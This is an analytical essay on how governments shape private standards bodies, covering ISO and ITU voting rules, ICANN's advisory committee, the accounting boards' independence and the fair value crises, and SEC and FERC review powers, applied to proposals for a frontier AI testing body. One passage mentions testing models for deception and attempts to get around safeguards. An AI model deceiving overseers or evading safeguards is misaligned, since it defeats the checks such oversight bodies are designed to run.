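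SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, according to ISO. If four participating members abstained, 18 voted in favour and 9 voted against, and nine other national bodies all voted in favour, the draft would exactly meet both conditions. Two-thirds of the participating members' votes (18 of 27) would be in favour, and one-quarter of all votes (9 of 36) would be against. A single changed vote could then defeat the draft.

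| Change from the starting ballot | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 27 (66.7%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | Passes |
| One observing member switches to no | 18 of 27 (66.7%) | 10 of 36 (27.8%) | Fails |
| One observing member abstains instead of voting yes | 18 of 27 (66.7%) | 9 of 35 (25.7%) | Fails |
| One participating member switches to no | 17 of 27 (63%) | 10 of 36 (27.8%) | Fails |
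| One participating member's no vote lacks technical comments | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 8 of 35 (22.9%) | Passes |

With 36 votes cast, ten votes against always block the draft, so a government that controls its national body needs nine allies to stop a text, whether or not they are participating members. If only the 27 participating members voted, seven votes against would be enough, because the one-quarter limit would then be stricter than the two-thirds rule. Low turnout among the other national bodies can therefore make blocking easier.

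A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If technical changes are made, the draft may go to a final six-week vote under the same two conditions, with no further technical changes allowed. If it fails that vote, it returns to the committee, which can revise it, publish it as a less formal technical specification or cancel it. A coalition of governments can therefore block a standard, but it cannot write the replacement unless it also persuades the committee.

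### The International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are 194 states. Hundreds of companies, universities and other organisations also pay to join its technical work. Companies write many of the drafts, but states have special powers over approval.

These powers are greatest for standards with policy or regulatory implications. The ITU first asks its member states whether a study group may consider the text for approval, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree. At the deciding meeting, a single state can then stop the text by opposing it. In the SC 42 example, the same government would have needed nine allies to do this. Most technical texts follow a faster procedure, which can end without a meeting if nobody raises a substantial comment. If one of these texts does go to a meeting for decision,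 at least two states must oppose it to stop it.

Governments at the ITU therefore have formal control over some standards, although no single government can impose a text. This also gives companies a reason to seek governments' support. In 2019 Huawei, with support from China's industry ministry and state-owned carriers, proposed that the ITU work on a new design for internet protocols. The United States and European countries opposed the plan, partly because they feared it would give states more control over networks, and the ITU did not adopt it.

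The ITU has so far mattered less for AI than SC 42 has. Roberts and Ziosi note that the ITU's AI standards have mostly concerned the use of AI within networks. If work on frontier models moved to the ITU, ministries would gain power at the approval stage, and technical disputes could more easily become diplomatic ones.

### ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private non-profit organisation in California that coordinates the internet's domain names. More than 180 governments belong to its Governmental Advisory Committee. The committee's chair attends meetings of ICANN's board but has no vote there. What gives the committee its influence is a set of duties that ICANN's bylaws place on the board:

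1. The board must take the committee's advice on public policy into account.
2. If the board intends to act against the advice, it must tell the committee and give its reasons.
3. If the committee adopted the advice without any formal objection from a member government, at least 60 per cent of the board must vote to reject it.
4. After such a vote, both sides must try in good faith to find a solution that each can accept. If they fail, the board may go ahead but must again explain why.

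The 60 per cent threshold requires only one more vote than an ordinary majority of the full board. The board has 16 voting directors, so rejection takes ten votes instead of nine. In 2014 ICANN proposed a two-thirds threshold, which would have required 11 votes, but many of its participants objected that this would give governments too much power. ICANN settled on 60 per cent in 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight role. In most cases the duty to explain and negotiate probably protects governments more than the extra vote does.

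In March 2011 the board approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, by nine votes to three with four abstentions, although several governments strongly opposed it. If the governments had given consensus advice against the domain and today's threshold had applied, the board would have been one vote short.

The dispute over .amazon was a longer test. Amazon, the retailer, applied for the domain in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected because the name also belongs to a region they share with several other countries. The United States at first blocked consensus in the advisory committee but then chose to stay neutral, and in July 2013 the committee advised that the application should not proceed. Under the rules of that application round, such consensus advice created a strong presumption against approval. The board followed the advice in May 2014.

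Amazon challenged the decision before an independent review panel. In July 2017 the panel found that the board had broken ICANN's bylaws. The governments had given no adequate public policy reason for their advice, and the board had not looked for one itself before following it. The panel told the board to evaluate the application again. Amazon and the governments of the region negotiated for years without reaching an agreement. In May 2019 the board allowed the application to proceed, over the objections of Brazil and its neighbours, and the domain entered the internet's root directory in 2020.

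The outcome is good evidence that ICANN's board can oppose governments and survive. But for three years the board had treated the advice almost as a veto, and it changed its position only after an outside panel made it judge the case for itself. A right to a reply protects the body's independence better if the adviser must give reasons too. ICANN's bylaws have required its advisory committees to give them since 2016.

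The committee's consensus rule also limits its members, because a single government can deprive the others of the 60 per cent protection by objecting, as the United States could have done in 2013. Advice with majority support can still reach the board, which must consider it and explain any departure from it, but the board can reject it by an ordinary majority.

### Whether silent observers change outcomes

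There is very little direct evidence on silent government observers in standards bodies. Nobody appears to have compared similar committees with and without them. The British Treasury sends a representative to a Bank of England committee, but this case offers little help because the representative may speak and has attended since the committee began, which leaves no earlier period for comparison.

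The closest good evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that staff had kept recordings of its meetings. The committee then agreed to publish transcripts after five years, so members knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the language of the transcripts and found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. By their measure, the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

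Being watched can therefore change a discussion, but this only weakly supports the idea that an observer changes a standard. The Fed's members expected the public to read their words years later, whereas a standards committee would have one official in the room, perhaps from the agency that regulates its members. In front of that official, company engineers might be slower to admit a weakness in their own model, but also less willing to propose something that plainly serves only their employer. These two effects could push a standard in opposite directions.

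A researcher could answer part of the question from SC 42's records. The secretariat must show what the committee did with each comment on a draft, so the researcher could compare how often the committee accepts suggestions from observing members and from participating members. This would measure the influence of written comments, but not of silent attendance. Outsiders cannot make the comparison because the working documents are behind a login.

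## Choosing the members and paying the bills

A government can shape a standards body's work by choosing its members or paying its bills, even if it never attends a meeting or decides any particular question. If a minister fills a committee with engineers who already believe that companies should keep their test results private, the committee is unlikely to require publication, even though each member can vote freely. Funding tends to influence a committee by making it cautious. A committee with one sponsor may avoid projects that might put next year's grant at risk, even if the sponsor never gives it an instruction.

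The influence a government gains by choosing a body's members and paying its bills does not show in any single vote, so outsiders have to look at the rules on how long members serve, who can dismiss them and who can withdraw the funding.

### Terms of office and removal

Long, staggered terms slow anyone who wants to remake a standards body. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes company accounting rules that more than 140 jurisdictions require. Under the *Constitution* (2021) of the IFRS Foundation, which runs the board, the IASB normally has 14 members, and nine must approve a standard. A first term lasts five years. If terms end at even intervals, someone who controls every appointment and renews no one would fill 2.8 seats a year. They would need a little over two years to gain the six votes that block a standard, and a little over three to gain the nine that pass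 one. Single ten-year terms would double both periods.

A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The European Central Bank removes that reason by giving members of its executive board a single non-renewable eight-year term. This would be harder to copy in AI bodies because members' technical experience could become outdated during such a long term. A member near the end of one today would have left their laboratory before ChatGPT was released.

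Fixed terms do not protect members whom the appointer can dismiss at will, so many independent bodies list the permitted grounds for dismissal. For the IASB these are poor performance, misbehaviour, incapacity and breach of contract. "Poor performance" gives the weakest protection, since whoever appoints the members also judges how they perform. The list also protects members only during their terms, because the constitution does not limit the grounds for refusing to renew a term.

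### Grants, fees and levies

| Source of money | Who can cut it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual government grant | The government, in any budget | The body may avoid annoying ministers |
| Voluntary contributions | Each contributor, at any time | Large contributors may expect a hearing |
| Levy set by law | Lawmakers, or whoever approves the amount | Companies cannot withhold it, but politicians can change it |
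| Sales and licences | Customers | People must pay to read or reuse the standard |

Enron, the American energy company, illustrates the problem with voluntary contributions. In early 2001, fundraisers for the new IASB asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. A partner at Enron's auditor wrote in an email that the company's chief accountant wanted to know whether the money would bring any formal or informal access to the standard-setting process. Enron collapsed that December, after years of misleading accounts.

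A levy protects a body best when many companies pay it, but there are few frontier developers. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord paid equal shares and one stopped paying during a lawsuit, the body would lose a sixth of its budget. Reserves reduce this risk. The IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the foundation's reserves at £49 million, enough for about nine months of spending.

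### How accounting separated its boards from their funders

Accounting has tested these safeguards for longer than most fields. Its standards determine, for example, whether a bank must report a loss on an unsold bond that has fallen in price, so companies have strong reasons to want to influence them. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that AI should copy how accounting keeps its boards independent.

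The international board began in 1973 as the International Accounting Standards Committee, which professional accounting bodies set up in London. Gadinis describes the committee as a club that changed only because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would not otherwise recognise its rules. The IASB replaced the committee in 2001. Full-time members of the IASB must give up their previous jobs, with no right to return, and a private foundation pays their salaries. Up to three members may work part-time and keep some other employment. The foundation's Trustees raise the money and appoint the members, so the people who write the standards do not ask companies for funds.

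The founders of the IASB copied an American design but left out the public authority above the trustees. Sir David Tweedie, the IASB's first chairman, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) that the American trustees had the SEC above them, but that no international equivalent existed. He said the rest of the world would not have accepted the European Commission in that role. In early 2009 the Trustees added a Monitoring Board of public authorities. Its first members were to be the responsible European commissioner, the heads of the SEC and of Japan's financial regulator, and two representatives of the international association of securities regulators.

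Under the IFRS Foundation's constitution, the Monitoring Board approves the appointment and reappointment of the 22 Trustees and the choice of their chair and vice-chairs. In March 2026, for instance, it approved a new vice-chair and three reappointments (IFRS Foundation, 2026). It decides by consensus, so one authority can probably hold up a candidate but cannot install its own. The Trustees alone appoint the members of the IASB, although Gadinis writes that the Monitoring Board took a veto over who sits on the standards board "and nothing else".

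Besides its veto, the Monitoring Board can recommend candidates, advise the Trustees on their duties, ask to meet the IASB's chair and refer issues to the IASB for "timely consideration". It cannot write or block a standard. Even the Trustees must stay out of technical matters, and they may discuss the IASB's agenda but not decide it.

The American board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), has a closer tie to government. It also dates from 1973, and the trustees of a private foundation appoint its members. The SEC has legal authority over listed companies' accounts but has long relied on private standards. After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set conditions for that reliance. According to *Financial Assurance*, in which the US government agency NTIA considers financial oversight as a model for AI, the main conditions are that the body must consider the need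 to keep its standards current and that the SEC must find it capable of improving financial reporting and protecting investors.

The same Act replaced voluntary contributions to FASB with a levy on listed companies. Each company pays in proportion to its market value, and the SEC reviews the amount each year. A company that dislikes a standard cannot retaliate by refusing to pay. The SEC has much more leverage over FASB, because it could object to the levy, withdraw its recognition of FASB or set a different accounting rule itself.

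### October 2008

In the financial crisis, accounting rules affected whether banks could keep operating normally. The international standard IAS 39 required banks to value the assets they held for trading at current market prices, or "fair value". As prices fell, banks reported losses, and in many countries those losses reduced the capital they held to meet regulators' requirements. American rules, unlike IAS 39, allowed a bank in rare circumstances to move such assets into a category valued at cost.

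On 7 October 2008 EU finance ministers asked for European banks to be treated the same as their competitors. The Commission had legislation ready for a "carve-out", which would remove parts of IAS 39 for use in Europe. That week the Trustees agreed to suspend the IASB's normal procedure. The board discussed an eight-day consultation but held none, and on Monday 13 October it changed the standard. Banks could backdate the change to 1 July.

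The EU's own checks were just as hurried. EFRAG, which advises the Commission on accounting, recommended the change on 14 October without public consultation, according to its *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*. IAS Plus' *EC endorses IAS 39 reclassification amendment* (2008) reports that the Commission had approved the change and published it as law by 16 October.

Tweedie told the House of Commons Treasury Committee a month later that the board had faced "a blunt threat". He defended the decision by arguing that a carve-out would have let banks move assets without controls or disclosure, whereas the IASB's version required disclosure. He also admitted that the board had made a mistake in the rules for the changeover, saying, "That is what happens when you do not consult." Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008) reported that he had considered resigning.

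When the EU carved out part of the same standard a few years earlier, the IASB did not change its own text. By 2008 another carve-out could do the board more harm. In 2007 the SEC had begun to accept foreign companies' accounts under international standards without a reconciliation to American rules, and the IASB hoped the two systems would merge. Tweedie feared that the United States would abandon the project after a second European carve-out. The Commission could only delete words from the standard within Europe, but the risk of losing American support gave it influence over the worldwide text.

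*Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* (2022) measured what banks did with the change. Of 302 banks in 39 countries, 124 used it in the 2008 financial year, and 82 of those increased their regulatory capital as a result. They gained about €19.1 billion, just under 9 per cent of the capital the sample gained from all the measures studied, compared with €107.8 billion from government support. Backdating made the option unusually attractive, because until the end of October managers could choose which assets to move after seeing how far their prices had fallen. In 2009 only eight banks gained capital from it, about €0.5 billion in all.

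Investors generally took a bank's use of the option as a bad sign. Share prices fell by about 1 per cent when banks announced it, unless they announced other support at the same time. Banks that reclassified assets were in worse condition in later years, although the study does not claim that the accounting caused this. The rushed change therefore gave some banks more time but did little to improve their condition.

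In a declaration that month, the Commission promised further amendments "by all legal means if necessary", according to IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008). On 27 October a Commission official sent the IASB three new requests for action before the end of the year. The board had given in in early October, but this time it held public meetings first, and it never granted the request to let banks reclassify assets they had chosen to hold at fair value.

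The constitution now lets the IASB shorten a public consultation only in exceptional circumstances and with the approval of three-quarters of the Trustees, or 17 votes when all 22 are in office. The IASB may not skip the consultation entirely.

### Spring 2009

FASB also gave way to political pressure, even though it had a secure levy and a public supervisor. Its chairman, Robert Herz, appeared before a House subcommittee on 12 March 2009. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, warned that if the standard-setters did not act, "Congress will have no other option than to act itself". FASB proposed changes four days later and adopted them on 2 April, after little more than two weeks of consultation, according to *Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value*.

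The changes gave companies more room to use judgement when a market had become inactive, and let them keep part of the loss on some damaged securities out of their reported profit. FASB approved the second change by only three votes to two, so its members did not all go along with Congress.

Pulliam and McGinty's *Congress Helped Banks Defang Key Rule* traced the congressional pressure to a lobbying campaign by financial firms. According to *Banks Sway Govt to Change Rules*, The Daily Beast's summary of the article, 31 firms spent $27.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2009. That sum also covered lobbying on other issues, so the cost of the accounting campaign alone is unclear.

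The change quickly raised profits at 45 financial firms, adding more than $3 billion in total to their first-quarter earnings, according to an accounting expert cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Banks decry regulator’s proposed rule changes*. Bank of New York Mellon gained the most, over $838 million, and reported a quarterly profit of $369 million, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. Without the change it would have reported a loss. These firms chose to apply the rules a quarter before they became compulsory, so the figures probably exaggerate what a typical bank gained.

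Kanjorski argued that valuing assets at market prices made the crisis worse. This was a serious argument, because prices in a panic can be a poor guide to what an asset will eventually pay. An expert panel that advised both accounting boards nevertheless criticised the "excessive pressure" on them to make "rapid, piecemeal, uncoordinated and prescribed changes". In 2010 FASB went in the opposite direction and proposed extending fair value to most loans, but it largely dropped the proposal the next year after widespread opposition.

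The EU and Congress both got their way by threatening to change the accounting rules by law, not through appointments or money. A levy and long terms for members do nothing to prevent such threats. The Monitoring Board, which did not exist in October 2008, would probably not have stopped the EU either, since the European commissioner responsible for accounting has a seat on it.

Elected politicians may have good reasons to override an accounting standard. The problem in both cases was that they got the change without voting for it. If Congress had passed its own rule, its members would have had to defend the text, and FASB could have kept its standard and explained why it disagreed. When a board gives way first, the public mistakes a partly political decision for an expert one. But Tweedie was probably right that the EU's own version would have been worse. A board in that position has to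 choose between protecting its independence and limiting the damage.

### Money and appointments since the crisis

The IASB received £28.3 million in 2025. Contributions from jurisdictions made up 48 per cent, sales and licences 43 per cent, and companies and other contributors most of the rest. Lugo (2026) reports in *Outlook 2026* that only about a quarter of the jurisdictions that use the standards pay towards them. The IFRS Foundation ranks funding as its greatest risk, and to save money it is cutting the IASB from 14 members to 10 by the end of 2028. Under the 2021 constitution, a board of 13 or fewer needs eight votes to approve a standard. Unless the foundation changes that rule, three members of a ten-person board could block a standard, compared with six today.

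The foundation has a second board, which writes standards on how companies report climate and other sustainability risks. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", the SEC might review its 2007 decision to accept international accounts. He also urged the foundation to put accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025). A supervisor might reasonably worry about a board's finances, but Atkins was using access to American markets to influence spending by a foundation whose budget the SEC cannot set.

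The appointments are harder to interpret. Andreas Barckow's term as IASB chair ended in June 2026, and the Trustees did not renew it. Lugo asked why, and the foundation replied that appointments were confidential. In August it named Sam Woods, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to succeed Barckow for five years. Steven Maijoor, a former head of the EU's securities regulator, will chair the Trustees from January 2027, according to Haufe's *Nachfolgeregelungen der IFRS-Stiftung abgeschlossen* (2026).

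No public evidence suggests that a government wanted Barckow to leave or picked Woods. But because the Trustees gave no reasons, outsiders cannot rule out either possibility, and the next chair knows that renewal is uncertain but not what would earn it. The foundation could easily publish a short explanation. Experienced regulators may also share governments' outlook without taking instructions from them.

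### Should AI copy the accounting boards?

Gadinis begins with the problem of presidential control. He writes that, after a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so a new AI regulator would too. He raises the same objection to a Treasury plan for an AI version of FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. He notes that AI companies already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release. In his view, the companies lack a written standard from an independent body and auditors to verify that each company has met it.

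Gadinis has a reasonable precedent in the accounting boards. They have lasted for decades, much of the world uses their work, and their members do not depend on one company for their salaries. But the reform of 2001 needed government pressure. By Gadinis's own account, the accountants' club changed because the SEC would not recognise its standards. AI companies meeting under the White House Accord face no similar pressure, because no agency has said it will refuse standards from a body they control.

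If the United States copied FASB closely, presidential control would also return through the agency overseeing the AI standards board. The SEC recognises FASB and reviews its levy, and by Gadinis's reasoning it is among the agencies that answer to the White House. A president who could not dismiss a board member might still direct the agency that recognised the board. The international version spreads this power among several governments. The United States could block a candidate for Trustee but could not choose one alone. An AI board on that model would be better protected from any single president, provided that other countries agreed to join and pay.

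A common objection is that AI has no settled profession. When the accounting boards began, thousands of qualified accountants, with exams, licences and a shared method of bookkeeping, already prepared and audited company accounts, so the boards had to choose among established practices. In AI, no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out. It expresses doubt that choosing the right board members can solve this, and proposes that institutions with proven capacity, such as the research organisation RAND, carry out the evaluations alongside civil rights groups.

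The lack of an established profession also makes it harder to keep the board independent. An accounting board can recruit retired auditors, regulators and academics who know the subject well. Most people with comparable knowledge of AI still work for the developers, and many own shares in them. Requiring them to leave their jobs and sell those shares would protect the board's judgement but could leave it with few current experts. Part-time seats would help, though they would bring back some of the conflicts of interest that accounting removed in 2001. This objection may weaken with time, since a credible standard would give auditors something to train for.

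The second objection is that AI can hurt people who never dealt with its developer. Accounting standards exist mainly to inform investors, who chose to put money into a company and can sell their shares if they distrust its figures. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, disclosure would not protect the patients. Accounting boards also have no experience of deciding how much danger a company may impose on other people.

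The crises of 2008 and 2009 strengthen this objection. Politicians put most pressure on the accounting boards when their standards affected people other than investors, because a failing bank could harm depositors, borrowers and taxpayers. A standard for frontier AI would affect such people all the time. After a serious incident, a legislature might demand a stricter standard within days, or a weaker one if a rival country seemed to be moving ahead. An AI board would therefore need to adopt an emergency procedure in advance, with a minimum period for public comment and a duty to publish any request from a government. Its supervisors would also need to represent the public at risk, so securities regulators alone would be a poor choice to approve its trustees.

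## Approving, returning or rewriting a finished standard

Some governments, including the US government in several industries, wait until a private body has finished a standard and then decide whether it takes effect. The SEC, which supervises the American accounting board, also reviews the rules that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes for stockbrokers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews the standards that keep the power grid stable. Both agencies can reject what they review, but only the SEC can rewrite it.

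Several people proposed an AI version of FINRA in 2026, but they wrote much more about the private body than about the powers of the agency that would oversee it.

### Five powers over a text

A supervisor's weakest power is to comment on a standard that will take effect anyway. If the supervisor can approve or return a standard, the text has no legal force until the supervisor accepts it, but the body makes any revisions. Some supervisors can also order the body to work on a neglected subject. A power to amend goes further because it lets the supervisor change the wording directly. The strongest power is to replace the body's standard with a government rule.

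| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over grid standards |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft | Yes | Yes |
| Approve or refuse a finished text | Yes | Yes, and it must return a text it refuses |
| Order work on a subject | In some areas | Yes |
| Amend the text | Yes, after public notice | No |
| Replace it with a government rule | Yes | No |

Suppose, in the earlier example of outside testing, that current rules require none before a model's release, the standards body wants two weeks and the supervisor wants six. If the supervisor can only approve or return the standard, the body can propose two weeks and expect approval, because two is closer to six than zero is. A body that wanted ten weeks could get them too, because ten is four away from six and zero is six away. A supervisor that can amend the standard would change either proposal to six weeks.

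A supervisor with the power to order work can approve the two-week testing period now, so that some testing begins, and order the body to submit a longer one by a fixed date. If it instead refused the text and waited for a better one, nobody would have to test anything in the meantime.

### How a FINRA rule reaches the SEC

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public, about 3,200 in all, must belong to it. It writes rules for these firms, inspects them and fines those that break the rules.

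FINRA's board normally has 22 members: 11 from outside the industry, ten from within it, and the chief executive. Small member firms elect three of the ten industry governors, medium-sized firms elect one and large firms elect three. The SEC appoints no governors, although it can remove one who has wilfully broken securities law or abused the position. FINRA receives no federal grant and raises more than $1 billion a year, mainly from fees on firms' income, staff and trades and from charges for registering brokers.

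A significant rule change usually goes through four steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft the rule, often after a public consultation, and the board approves it.
2. FINRA files the text with the SEC and explains its purpose and its effect on competition.
3. The SEC publishes the proposal, and anyone may comment.
4. The SEC has 45 days, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve the rule, disapprove it or open formal proceedings. Proceedings can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC still has not decided, the rule counts as approved.

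The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws, so in principle it cannot refuse one merely because it would have written something different. But those laws include broad aims, such as protecting investors, which leave plenty of room for disagreement. The SEC must also judge for itself whether a rule is consistent with the laws. In 2017 a federal appeals court faulted it for relying too heavily on a clearing house's own analysis when approving the clearing house's plan.

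One long dispute concerned the deletion of customer complaints from brokers' public records. Investors can look up these records in a free database, and brokers can ask arbitrators to delete a complaint. In September 2020 FINRA filed a rule to make deletion harder. The SEC published it and later opened proceedings on whether to disapprove it. FINRA withdrew the proposal in May 2021 to consider changes and filed a new version in July 2022. The SEC approved that version on 12 April 2023, 240 days after publishing it. Three specially trained arbitrators must now all agree before deleting a complaint, and state regulators may take part in the hearing.

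The SEC never formally rejected the first version, so counts of disapprovals omit this episode and understate the SEC's influence. FINRA files a few dozen rule changes in a typical year, and the SEC rarely disapproves one outright. All the self-regulatory organisations under the SEC, including the stock exchanges, together file well over a thousand a year. Most of these take effect immediately because they concern fees or routine matters, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

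### When the SEC writes the words

A 1975 law lets the SEC add to, delete from or cancel a self-regulatory organisation's rules. The SEC has used this power only a handful of times, mostly in the first 15 years. In 1988 it used the power to stop exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting rights of existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck down that rule in 1990, holding that the SEC had regulated matters of company law, which is mainly left to the states. Arthur Levitt, who became the SEC's chairman in 1993, then urged the markets to adopt similar limits themselves. By the end of 1994 the two main exchanges and FINRA's predecessor had done so, and the SEC approved their rules.

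The SEC can also make its own rule without changing the private text. FINRA had long required brokers to recommend only investments that suited the customer. In 2019 the SEC adopted a stricter rule, Regulation Best Interest, for recommendations to ordinary investors. FINRA then amended its own rule to exclude those recommendations, which left most of the subject under the SEC's rule.

The SEC seldom needs these powers because FINRA knows they exist. A FINRA committee that expects the SEC to write a stricter rule has a good reason to propose one first. An AI standards body under the same law would probably do the same, so how often its supervisor had amended a text would be weak evidence of who had decided the content.

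Control over a standard's text does not guarantee control over how the body uses it. In 2021 the SEC approved a FINRA rule that lets FINRA label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, that found FINRA restricted no brokerages in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. The rule gives firms a chance to cut staff before FINRA restricts them, so this does not prove that FINRA was lenient. But Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply, a problem that a process for approving rules does not catch.

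### FERC and the power grid

Until 2005 most reliability standards for the American grid were voluntary. After a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made the standards compulsory through section 215 of the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified a private organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write them. Electricity companies and other interested groups vote on the drafts, NERC's independent trustees adopt them, and FERC reviews the adopted standards.

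FERC may approve a standard if it is fair and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's expertise on technical content, a duty the SEC does not have toward FINRA. If FERC disapproves a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC. It may also order NERC to submit a standard, or a change to one, that "addresses a specific matter", but Congress gave it no power to write the text itself. FERC could withdraw NERC's certification, but then it would have nobody to write the standards.

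FERC set the pattern with its first large decision, in March 2007. It approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. It also ordered changes to 56 of the 83. This was the middle course from the testing example, since the approved standards became enforceable and FERC could still review most of them again after NERC revised them.

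Outright returns are much rarer. In April 2012 FERC sent back a NERC planning standard that let a company plan to cut off customers after a single piece of equipment failed, as long as it had discussed the plan in an open process. FERC thought this too vague to enforce. NERC's next version limited such planned cuts to 75 megawatts, and FERC approved it in 2013. This is close to how an approve-or-return power should work, since FERC explained the problem and NERC worked out the solution.

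The prospect of a return can be enough to get a standard rewritten. In November 2013 FERC proposed to send back a group of standards on how operators run the grid from day to day. NERC asked for time, rewrote them and won approval two years later. Supervisors, like committees, can also ask for too much, and FERC has dropped some of its own demands. Also in November 2013, it let NERC retire 34 requirements that added little to reliability and withdrew 41 earlier orders for changes that NERC had not yet made.

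### An order that contained most of the answer

In April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. No mandatory standard covered physical attacks. On 7 March 2014, after press reports and letters from senators, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit one.

FERC described the standard in some detail. Owners would have to identify the facilities whose loss could bring down a large part of the grid, assess the threats to each, and write and carry out a security plan. Someone other than the owner would have to check the list of facilities, and the owner would have to keep sensitive information confidential.

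NERC submitted its standard in 77 days, and the standard followed FERC's outline almost step for step. NERC still made substantive decisions, such as which substations owners had to assess and how often. Companies could not easily have voted the standard down, because in 2010 FERC had made NERC change its procedures so that a ballot could not defeat a FERC order.

FERC approved the standard that November but objected to the word "widespread." NERC had written that a facility was critical if its loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC thought that companies might use the word to exclude important sites. FERC could not delete the word itself, so it told NERC to remove it or solve the problem in another way. NERC removed it, and FERC approved the new text in July 2015, about eight months after objecting.

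An order to act can leave a standards body more freedom than this. In 2016 FERC told NERC to write a standard on the security of equipment and software that grid companies buy from suppliers. FERC set four objectives, including checks that software is genuine and controls on suppliers' remote access, but did not require particular methods. Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur dissented because she thought FERC should have consulted on a proposal first. FERC approved the standard in October 2018, and companies had to comply from October 2020. If an AI standard took as long, several generations of models would be released before a test became compulsory.

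A determined supervisor can therefore get most of the content it wants without the power to write standards. The limit on FERC is still useful, because FERC has to put its demands in a public order with reasons, and NERC may offer an alternative that works equally well. By contrast, in the 2008 accounting dispute the European Commission had no formal power to demand the change, and the board had a few days to decide. Since 2015 the energy secretary has also been able to issue temporary orders, each lasting up to 15 days, if the president declares a grid security emergency, so FERC does not have to push a permanent standard through in a week to deal with one.

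### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body to test frontier models before release. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, with FINRA as a model. The industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need to attract leading researchers and pay for large amounts of computing. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

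The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether it was openly released. Other models would be exempt. Developers would share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

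Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU code, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

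Hassabis also doesn't say what the federal overseer could do about a test it disliked. Simply copying the SEC's powers would cause two problems, the first of which is delay. He suggests updating the tests about every quarter at first. If the overseer took the full 240 days to approve one set, two newer sets would be due before it finished. Copying the SEC's treatment of routine rules could avoid this, because the standards body could use new tests immediately and the overseer could suspend them within a fixed period.

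The other problem is secrecy. Hassabis wants the body to eventually keep some tests secret from developers so that they cannot train their models to pass. The SEC, by contrast, has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. A supervisor could hold a public review of the risks to be tested and the pass mark, while a few officials with security clearance checked the confidential test questions. The public would then have a say on how much risk is acceptable, and developers would still not see the test questions.

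The supervisor should review the benchmarks that define a frontier model as closely as the tests. Raising a threshold slightly could exempt a company from the whole system without changing any safety requirement.

### Why the administration's draft stalled

The Trump administration was working on a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried on 20 July, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The plan would give Wall Street firms and technology companies a larger role in jointly setting safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the new body and which tests it would run.

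Accounts differ on which part of government would be in charge of the watchdog. Bloomberg's sources said it would report to the SEC, although the SEC's exact role was unsettled. Gadinis, the law professor who wants AI oversight modeled on the accounting boards, describes the idea as a Treasury plan. Both may be right, because one department can design a body that another agency supervises.

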